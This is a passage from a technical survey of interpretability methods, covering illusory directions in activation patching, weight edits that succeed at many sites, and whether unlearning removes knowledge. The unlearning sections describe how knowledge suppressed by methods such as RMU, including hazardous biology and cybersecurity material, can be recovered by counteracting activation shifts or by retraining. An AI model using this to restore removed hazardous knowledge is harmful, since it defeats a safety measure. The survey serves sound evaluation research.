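Ablation does not expose the illusion, because ablating v is the same as patching along it from an input of 0. This sets h₂ to −0.5, which adds −1 to the output and cancels the 1 from h₃. Mean ablation has the same flaw, since it amounts to patching from the average input. By the usual standards, v would therefore count as both necessary and sufficient.

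Patching both successful directions together gives 9. If they were redundant copies, so that either one was enough, the output would stay at 5. The interaction contrast is 1 − 5 − 5 + 9 = 0, so the two effects add. This rules out redundancy but does not show which direction the network uses, because both contribute equally to the sum.

The most useful tests examine the components of v, h₁ and h₂. Patching either one alone has no effect, nor does patching both together, even though v lies in the plane they span. Holding h₂ at its ordinary value of 0 stops the patch along v from working but does not affect the network's normal output or the patch on h₃.

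Unnatural activations are a less reliable sign that a patch has opened an unused route. The patch along v gives h₂ a value that no input produces, but patching h₃ also produces an unnatural state, because it makes h₃ differ from h₁, and the two are equal on every input. This mismatch is harmless only because nothing depends on h₁.

These tests depend on using the three units as axes. Makelov and colleagues show that the axes can be rotated so that v takes the role of h₃, alongside a disconnected and a dormant direction. h₃ is then a mixture of those two directions. They accept that the labels are artificial in this example, and base their argument on real networks, where attention heads and MLPs are separate components that tend to do different things.

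### Evidence from GPT-2

In the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small pass on the position of the repeated name, and name-mover heads in later layers use it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching makes the output follow the other input. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured the percentage fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100% removes the preference for the correct name, and a larger fall reverses it.

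| Location | Learned direction | Only the part that later steps can use | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so its hidden activations have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions that cannot affect anything later. The learned direction lost most of its effect without its component in that null space. The residual stream has no such null space, so Makelov and colleagues approximated the split there by separating the directions that the name-mover heads' queries depend on from the rest.

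Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. This matches the toy network, where one direction in a plane works and the whole plane does nothing. It could also mean that the MLP carries two real signals that normally cancel. To test that possibility, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. That direction had a larger effect than the first one. The random MLP was never part of the model, so its direction could not reflect anything the model had learned to do there.

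They conclude that such directions probably exist in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, they found directions along which patching changed its answers to factual questions, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. These patches also stopped working without their null-space component, and patching the whole MLP had little effect. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking what a direction does inside the model as well as its effect on the output.

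### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that removing the null-space component can also make a genuine direction fail. The toy network's output depends only on the amount along (0, 2, 1). The part of h₃ along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives only 20% of the original effect. The same calculation for v gives 40%, so the illusory direction does better than the genuine one on this test.

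These percentages depend on not rescaling the vectors to length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, but it removes the loss. Both vectors become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that direction changes the output to exactly x′. The test therefore doesn't distinguish h₃ from v, with or without rescaling. This supports the broader objection that a real signal can lie partly in a null space, so losing the effect does not prove an illusion. The evidence from the whole-MLP patch and the random weights doesn't depend on this test.

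Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a percentage fall in the logit difference can look large when the model had almost no preference before the patch. But GPT-2 had a clear preference here. Its normal logit difference averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a fall of 46.7% would leave odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads contribute to the position signal, so changing one component may not be enough to reverse the answer.

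The objection to the factual experiments is stronger because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer. The name experiments avoid this problem because their test sentences used new names and a new template.

The two sides mostly agree on the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own runs, patching reversed the answer in about 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The two sides disagree about what the explanation should describe. Wu and colleagues consider a direction that produces the right behaviour when patched to be a discovery about the network's causal structure, and they think one network can have several correct descriptions. They would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues want an explanation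 of what each component does on normal inputs.

Someone counting representations needs the second kind of explanation, because the patch along v does not reveal a second place where the toy network normally gets its answer.

### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, a later study, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a way to measure part of the disagreement. They compare patching along each learned direction with patching the entire activation at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching along a complete set of orthogonal directions add up to the effect of patching the entire activation.

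In the toy network, patching everything changes the output by 4. Patching h₃ alone also changes it by 4, as does patching along v. Patching along the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, changes it by −4, so the three effects sum to 4. Two orthogonal patches can each reproduce the full effect only because the third direction has the opposite effect. Likewise, if ten orthogonal directions each reproduced the full effect, the effects of the others would have to sum to −9 times that effect. Finding many patches that each reproduce the full effect is therefore evidence of cancellation among directions rather than of many separate contributions.

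DAS usually trains a direction with a loss that rewards larger effects, so patching that direction tends to have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

The researchers also mapped six small language models, patching one part of the sentence at one layer at a time. At 4,630 places, patching the whole activation had no clear positive effect, even when they also patched one other part of the sentence. Standard DAS still found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of these places. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. About 75% of the total effect disappeared when the researchers held attention weights at their normal values. The patches therefore worked largely by changing where later heads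 attend, a route that the linear toy network does not have.

Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation doesn't always show whether the network uses the direction. In the toy network, the two effects are exactly the same for v, so the comparison doesn't reveal the problem. For the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, patching the direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, at 140.7% against 123.6%. A larger effect shows that the choice of direction inflated the result, but the direction may still carry a signal that the network uses.

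### When the map between network and algorithm is too flexible

DAS is part of causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect on the output. To find the matching part, researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts the activation h into new coordinates. They compute φ(h), replace some coordinates with their values from another input, and convert the result back. DAS restricts φ to rotations, possibly with reflections.

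Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
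- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second and third assumptions, each activation corresponds to only one input, and at least one activation produces each answer. A flexible enough map can therefore perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network, by sending each combination of coordinates to an activation that gives the required answer.

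Sutter and colleagues tested this on the name task with Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. An eight-layer non-linear map achieved nearly perfect agreement throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model, even though the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Non-linear maps also worked on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Agreement under linear maps rose more closely with the model's performance.

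The theorem shows that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map failed. In another task, agreement with one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map. The researchers attribute this to the map being too small. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, though it doesn't settle how flexible a map should be.

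One response is to defend the restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers linearity plausible and says that no pretrained language model was known to hold a causal variable in non-linear form. A second response, from *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), is that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

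### Linear maps can fail too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that requiring a linear map is not enough, because such a map can join a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that steers the output, even if the network never connects them. This generalises the toy network example, since neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant in ordinary operation.

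One demonstration used a rule that English does not have, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one. In Pythia 1B, patching the subject's gender under a particular map changed the number of the verb. The map rotated the activation and then applied an invertible linear transformation to two coordinates. Rotations alone worked less well. An invertible linear map can amplify the difference it transfers, whereas a rotation can transfer at most half of it from one direction to an orthogonal one.

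The second case is harder to dismiss because researchers had proposed it as a real mechanism. When adding 27 and 64, a person carries a one into the tens column. Sutter and colleagues found a map in Llama 3.1 8B under which replacing this carry with the zero from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1%.

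This is good evidence that the model does not depend on the subspace, although Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of the model could have compensated. The test avoids the flaw in ablating v because it removes both ingredients instead of their mixture, as ablating h₁ and h₂ does in the toy network.

They also give geometric evidence, which is less conclusive. In both cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that steered the output, while for real subject-verb agreement the two could line up. But on tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of about 80 degrees between the average change in the final activation and the direction that determines the output, so nearly perpendicular directions are common even where the whole activation produces the behaviour.

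A further test would be to patch in the entire two-dimensional subspace from the other addition problem. If the model uses the subspace to carry the one, the tens digit should change. If the map has merely joined two unrelated directions, the answer should stay the same, as it does when both h₁ and h₂ are patched.

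## Edits: success at a location and what it says about storage

Unlike an activation patch, which takes its values from another run of the network, an edit to the weights can introduce values that no run has produced. This makes success easier to achieve and harder to interpret. Researchers have often edited part of a network to confirm that that part stores a fact or controls a behaviour. When edits succeed in many parts, one might conclude that the network stores the information in all of them.

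### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best where a network seems to store a fact. They studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that it completes correctly.

To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which in one example lowered the probability that the Space Needle is in "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the MLP outputs at one token position, in five neighbouring layers, to their values from the clean run. If p is the probability of the correct answer,

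tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised)

A score of 1 means that restoring those outputs fully recovers the answer. Each layer's score is the highest at any token position.

The researchers also edited the facts at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix so that the subject leads to a chosen false answer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. But tracing placed many of the facts far from layer 6, for example in layers 16 to 20.

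At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Success was nearly complete at all layers but one, which left tracing little to explain, so these figures are less informative than they look. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2%.

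ROME edits at the last layer probably fail for a reason unrelated to storage. ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and no attention head comes after the last layer's MLP to move that change to the position where the model predicts the answer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up over five or ten others. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) supports this idea. It reports that edited models sometimes return to the original answer when the prompt changes, partly because attention heads in later layers still hold the original fact. An edit can therefore succeed without replacing what the model had stored.

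Results from newer models are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied two models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in Dream, so a fault in tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts. Those averages can correlate across layers even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help to choose where to edit it.

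*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers of a Gemma 3 model to edit. Edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. The differences were larger on a measure of fine-grained generalisation, with scores of 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3 respectively.

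### Optimised edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how well the best possible edit at a location works. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They scored the model's answers by multiplying average truthfulness by average informativeness, since a model could be perfectly truthful by never answering.

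One study began with the method from *Inference-Time Intervention*, which trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful from false answers, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method shifts each selected head's output along the difference between its mean outputs for truthful and false answers. Shifting the selected heads scored much higher than shifting 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and shifting random heads often had no noticeable effect.

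The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the shifts, so a head with a poor probe may also get a noisy shift. This possibility weakens a result that would usually count as good evidence that the selected heads are special. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the computed shifts with optimised ones, trained on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the truthful answer relative to the false one, up to a set limit.

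Let o be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one vector. The edit changes the residual stream r to

r′ = r + (a·o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)

Here W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, b_h is the vector that the edit adds to the head's output, and a·o sets the edit's strength for each input. Training adjusts a and b. For comparison, Wang and Veitch trained an edit of the same kind that could act on every head in the model. They describe this as aligning the full model, although it leaves the MLPs unchanged.

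With optimised edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as all 1,024 together, but so did many of the same random sets that had performed poorly with the original method.

Wang and Veitch then drew 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit for each. Five of them matched the edit that used every head, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 9% to 40% of all heads would work, or roughly 90 to 410. The other 19 may be poor places to intervene, or training may have missed an edit that works there. Single heads needed a learning rate 20 times higher than the full edit, so the results could depend on the training settings.

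These edits were less local than the term "single head" suggests. Wang and Veitch restricted b to the chosen head, but a could respond to all 32 heads in the layer. The edit could therefore take information about the question from other heads, including any with accurate probes, and use the chosen head only for output. The experiment shows that many heads can deliver an effective change, but not that each could do so using only its own information.

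### Why an unrelated head can work

All heads write to the same residual stream, so an optimiser can use almost any of them to write whatever the later layers respond to.

A head in Alpaca-7B outputs 128 numbers, which W_h converts into a vector in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so the head can write only to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. If the behaviour depends on one readout direction, and this subspace is randomly oriented relative to it, the best vector the head can write has a cosine of about √(128/4,096) = 0.18 with that direction. To move the readout by a given amount, this vector must be about 5.7 times as long as one pointing along the readout direction. Nothing in the training prevents the vector from being that long. Under the same assumption, sixteen heads in one layer could together reach a cosine of about 0.71.

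An edit's success at a site then measures what the site can transmit to later layers rather than what it stores. Suppose a model answers truthfully when q = a + b is at least 1, where a is head A's contribution and b is head B's. Normally, a is 2 on questions the model answers truthfully and 0 on the rest, while b is always 0. The table shows what happens on a question the model normally answers falsely.

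| Intervention | a | b | q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| Optimised edit at A | 2 | 0 | 2 | Truthful |
| Optimised edit at B | 0 | 2 | 2 | Truthful |
| A's output from a truthful run | 2 | 0 | 2 | Truthful |
| B's output from a truthful run | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

The optimised edits work equally well at both heads, although only A carries the relevant information.

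Which kinds of edit work also depends on the site. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which edits a model with 124 million parameters, reports that an association written into an attention head cannot be confined to one token position, because the head's output mixes information from several positions. But changing the overall strength of a head worked about as reliably as changing that of an MLP unit. A failed edit may therefore be due to the type of edit rather than a lack of information at that site.

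Wang and Veitch conclude that editing success provides little or no evidence for localisation, and their results support this. They also suggest that truthfulness does not appear to be localisable, but this doesn't follow. If a successful edit at one head is not evidence that the head stores truthfulness, then successful edits at five heads are not evidence that it is spread over all five. The results would be the same if the model normally relied on a single head that was not in the sample.

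### What the evidence for localisation still supports

After optimisation, the selected heads outperformed random heads only on multiple-choice scores, and only slightly. These scores compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may matter for what the model "knows" even if they don't matter for controlling what it writes, though they caution that this is not rigorous evidence. The advantage may instead arise because the selected heads are easier to train, since the training also compared the probabilities of fixed truthful and false answers. Either way, the small advantage is evidence only that these heads are somewhat better places to change such probabilities.

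A better defence relies on patches that involve no optimisation. Replacing a site's whole output with its value from another run can transfer only information that the site already holds. Causal tracing is a patch of this kind, so the success of edits elsewhere does not refute it. As Hase and colleagues argue, tracing concerns where the model carries information about a fact, while editing concerns where changing the weights would best alter the answer.

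The original truthfulness method has part of this advantage, because it computes each shift from the head's own outputs. It works better at the selected heads than at random ones, which is some evidence that the selected heads carry information that can affect the answer. But the method multiplies the shift by an adjustable strength, which can take the output outside its normal range. A comparison with random heads also doesn't show that only the selected heads carry the information. And a successful patch doesn't show that information originates at the site, because the site may only pass on what earlier layers computed.

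Even when researchers choose where a fact is stored, another part of the model can be a better place to remove it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known parts of a model, and their localisation score identified these parts almost perfectly. But changing a set of small added matrices worked better for removing 35 of the 36 facts, so the part that held a fact was the better place to remove it for only 17.

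### Testing a claim that rests on an edit

The first control is the best edit at random sites, which should match the chosen site in type, size and approximate depth and receive the same training and tuning. A few random sites are not enough. If 5 in 24 heads can produce the behaviour, there is about a 50% chance that three random heads all fail, and about a 10% chance that ten do. A researcher who drew three failures might wrongly conclude that the chosen head was special. If the chosen site beats 19 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20, provided the researcher chose the site before seeing any edit results.

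The comparison is more informative when the edit has fewer adjustable numbers. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, a single-head edit has 4,224. Restricting a as well as b to the chosen head would reduce this to 256, and adding the same vector on every input would reduce it to 128. The researcher should also keep the size of the change within the range of the head's normal outputs, because otherwise a very long vector can make up for a head's weak influence on the readout.

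When edits succeed almost everywhere, their side effects may still distinguish the sites. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) adjusts the strength of each edit until all have the same intended effect. It then measures how much each edit changes the next-token probabilities at positions where the edited unit is inactive. A site where the edit is more disruptive is a worse place to intervene, but this doesn't show where the model stores the information.

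To study storage, researchers should prefer values taken from real runs. They can patch in the chosen site's whole output from a run with a different answer, then do the same at the random sites. Patching the whole output also avoids learned directions that open routes the network doesn't normally use.

| Best edit works at | Patch from a real run works at | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and random sites | None of them | Many sites can transmit the change; the edits don't show where the information is |
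| Chosen site only | None of them | The chosen site is a good place to control the behaviour but may not normally do so |
| Chosen and random sites | Chosen site only | The chosen site carries relevant information, though the edits alone could not have identified it |
| Chosen and random sites | Chosen and random sites | Several sites carry the information, as successive steps or as copies |

Redundancy could also make every patch to a single site fail, so the researcher should patch several sites together before ruling out storage at those sites. If patches work at several sites, patching an earlier one while holding a later one at its original value shows whether the earlier site acts only through the later one.

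## Unlearning: different changes that make a model stop answering

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data, such as private records or hazardous technical material. Retraining without that data would achieve this, but it is too expensive for a large model, so most methods adjust the existing weights. Researchers usually test for success by asking the model about the unwanted material and checking that it no longer gives the right answers but still answers other questions.

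Weight changes in many places can stop a behaviour, just as optimised edits at random heads can produce one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three outcomes. The model may only stop giving the answers, its internal representations may carry less of the information, or it may behave exactly like a model that was never trained on the data. A model can pass the usual unlearning test in any of these three cases.

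### Three ways to lose an answer

One account of how transformers store facts treats each MLP as a memory:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Each value vector vᵢ is a fixed row of the MLP's second matrix, while the coefficient mᵢ depends on the input. On this account, the value vectors store facts, the coefficients retrieve them, and later layers turn the result into an answer.

As a simplified example, suppose the strength of an answer is

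y = g × m × v

where v is the stored content, m is how strongly the question retrieves it, and g is how well the later layers pass it on. If v = 3, m = 2 and g = 1, then y = 6. Setting any of the three to zero makes y zero. Erasing the content, blocking its retrieval and disturbing the output can therefore involve entirely different weights and have the same effect. They interrupt one route at successive steps, so their success doesn't show that the network stores the fact in three places.

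The three changes differ in how easily later training can undo them. The model may use g for many facts, so training on other facts could restore g and bring back this answer. That training could not restore v, because v is the content of this fact only.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, describe a similar result from an earlier study, in which unlearning changed the coefficients in the final layers but left the value vectors intact.

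### Changing the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the location of an edit does matter if researchers choose it by its role in the computation. They studied facts about which sport an athlete plays, using Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Earlier research suggested that MLPs in early layers add the sport to the representation of the athlete's name, and that later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

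Guo and colleagues call the early stage fact lookup. To find it, they trained probes at every layer to predict the sport. They chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. For CounterFact, a more varied set of facts, they used path patching to find MLPs that affect the answer through the extraction components.

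They compared these lookup MLPs with components chosen at random, by causal tracing, and by attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching. Causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the final output, and they often favoured later layers. All these selections contained the same number of weights. One further baseline trained all the MLPs, and another trained the whole model.

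The table shows accuracy after training the models to forget the sport of every basketball player.

| Weights trained | Original question | Multiple choice | Other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
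| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

Training the components chosen by attribution patching gives almost the same result on the original question as training the lookup MLPs. But when the format changes, the attribution-patching model still chooses the right sport 77% of the time. The random components are a poor control because training them failed to suppress the answer even in the original format. Training the whole model did nearly as well as training the lookup MLPs, so the table supports the claim that output-based methods choose poor locations more strongly than the claim that the lookup MLPs are uniquely good.

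The score of 11% is also suspiciously low. If the questions offered the same four sports as the study's other tests, a model that knew nothing about the athletes would choose basketball about 25% of the time. Basketball is the right answer for every forgotten athlete and for none of the others, so suppressing the word "basketball" would be enough to score well in all three columns.

Another experiment avoids this problem by giving 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports a false sport each. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost answers after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. According to the appendix, however, editing random components or the whole model was "competitive" with editing the lookup MLPs. On CounterFact, recovery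 was at most 7% whichever weights were edited, so the test could not distinguish between the edits.

Probes gave similar results. Those on the early layers still identified the original sport almost perfectly after output-based edits, and identified it least often after lookup edits. Part of this difference is due to the architecture, because changing a late layer cannot alter the activations in earlier layers.

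### Attributed weights against random weights

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether changing the weights that seem to store a fact helps a model unlearn it. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to remove a tenth of them from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Stronger unlearning usually damages other knowledge more, so they plotted retention against forgetting and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

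Three attribution methods each selected the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant. In OLMo, changing these vectors gave areas of 0.508 to 0.542, compared with 0.582 for a random 10%. In Llama, random vectors gave 0.529 and the best attribution method gave 0.525, a difference within the variation between random selections.

Attribution might have failed because it chose the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues first trained a model only on the facts it should keep. They then taught it the remaining facts by training only a random 10% of its value vectors, so they knew which weights had stored the new facts. They then tried to remove the new facts by changing either those vectors or a random set of the same size that did not overlap with them.

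The correct vectors had no clear advantage with any of four unlearning methods in either model. The smallest p-value was 0.31, and the average difference in area between the two choices was at most 0.018. Five runs per comparison are too few to show that the two choices are equivalent, but knowing the location seems unlikely to help much in this setting.

The result might also have arisen because the methods were trained only on the model's final outputs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues therefore trained each MLP to reproduce the output it gives in the model that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones. This may be because other vectors in an MLP can cancel the contribution of those that store the facts, which would leave the stored content in place. The study did not include a relearning test that could detect this.

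These findings are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, who compared different stages of the computation. Lee, Hwang and colleagues compared two sets of vectors drawn at random from the whole model, so the stage may matter even if the choice of weights within it does not.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *LACUNA* that the exact weights matter too. They planted invented people's personal details in known weights of two OLMo models. They measured how well the size and direction of each weight's change identified the weights with planted details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three existing unlearning methods scored 0.50 to 0.52, while an "oracle" method restricted to the correct weights scored about 0.91.

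In the larger model, the oracle and an existing method, MemFlex, both reduced the share of correctly reproduced email-address tokens to 1.6%. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other people's details to see whether forgotten addresses would return. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, while the researchers describe MemFlex as highly susceptible. For phone and driving-licence numbers, another method, SimNPO, was as resistant as the oracle, although its choice of which weights to change was barely better than random.

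The oracle's advantage for email addresses may come partly from its training objective, which differed from SimNPO's, as well as from the location of the weights it changed. Applying the oracle's objective to an equally large random set of weights would separate the two explanations.

### Recovering facts left out of retraining

A common unlearning method, RMU, trains a model so that its activations on unwanted topics move towards a large random vector, while its activations on other topics stay the same. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) counteracted this shift in one model with 7 billion parameters and recovered about 71% of the score lost to unlearning on a biology test and 45% on a cybersecurity test. They attribute the rest of the loss to deeper changes, but failing to recover it with one method is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

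Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered most of the same model's lost accuracy by retraining it. They divided the forgotten facts into two groups, retrained the model on one and measured its accuracy on the other. The facts must be independent, so that learning one group does not help the model guess the other. If accuracy on the second group recovers, the information must have remained in the weights.

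They define

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of original model after retraining

For facts the model learned during its original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested, at settings that did little damage to other abilities. For invented people's birthdays, which the model had learned through later fine-tuning, the rate was again high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods.

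The formula doesn't correct for guessing. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a recovery rate below 35% may mean almost no recovery. Recently added facts may be easier to remove, which limits what studies based on TOFU, including the controlled test by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, can show about older knowledge.

In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so they knew the facts were still present in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others. The unlearning had suppressed the answers at a later stage.

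The simplified example explains why training on some facts can restore others. The held-out facts are independent of the training facts, so training cannot supply their content and must have repaired something the two groups share, such as g. This shared step can come early. In the 32-layer model that Arditi and Chughtai studied, RMU's disturbance began at layer 8.

The test can miss knowledge that is still present. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining might not recover the facts if a method hid each one in a separate part of the model. The test can also suggest hidden knowledge where there is none. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of loosely related data can reverse unlearning. But in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn that some evaluations add substantial new information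 to the model. Researchers can check for this by giving the same training to a model that never learned the facts.

### Comparing methods inside the model

Newer studies compare many unlearning methods by looking at activations. Lee, Kim and Jo use three models: a full model trained on all the data, a reference model trained without the unwanted facts, and an unlearned version of the full model. At each layer, they patch activations from the reference model into the full model and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model:

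erasure at a layer = drop with unlearned activations / drop with reference activations

They limit this ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers where the reference activations cause a clear drop, giving more weight to layers with larger drops. A score of 0 means the full model can still produce the answer from the unlearned model's activations. A score of 1 means those activations are no more useful than the reference model's.

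They tested 150 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearned with eight methods. At each method's best settings by overall evaluation, scores ranged from 0.25 for training the model to reply "I don't know" to 0.87 for the UNDIAL method. Only UNDIAL and one other method exceeded 0.77, the threshold that best separated models with the knowledge from models without it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress answers at the output while the activations keep the knowledge. The range of scores suggests this is truer of some methods than others.

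Depth can also vary within a model. One "I don't know" model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on every other type, including people's names and book titles.

Less direct measurements can be misleading. In one example, decoding the answer from intermediate activations with the model's final matrix gave an erasure score of 0.80, while patching gave 0.21. The activations had changed form, so the final matrix could no longer decode them, but later layers could still use them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) judges reversibility partly by the similarity of activations and the sensitivity of the weights. Lee, Kim and Jo found that these two kinds of measure ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it only about 65% and 71% of the time, compared with 97% for the patching score.

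A high patching score shows that the activations no longer supply the information on the questions tested. The weights may still contain it, because an early change that blocks retrieval could also produce a high score. RMU scored 0.67 at its chosen setting, but Deeb and Roger showed by retraining that it can leave most of the knowledge recoverable.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) used patching between models to study the later steps. They inserted activations from a model trained on facts about invented authors into a model that had never learned those facts. On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens, because some are easy to guess. With one inserted activation vector per token, it predicted all of them.

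The layers after the insertion therefore did not need to store these facts to produce the answers. They performed a general step that many facts can share, so suppression could plausibly act there. The layer from which insertion worked reliably varied widely between inputs, so answers are not all complete at the same layer. This variation is more informative than success near the output, which would be unsurprising because activations there almost determine the next token.

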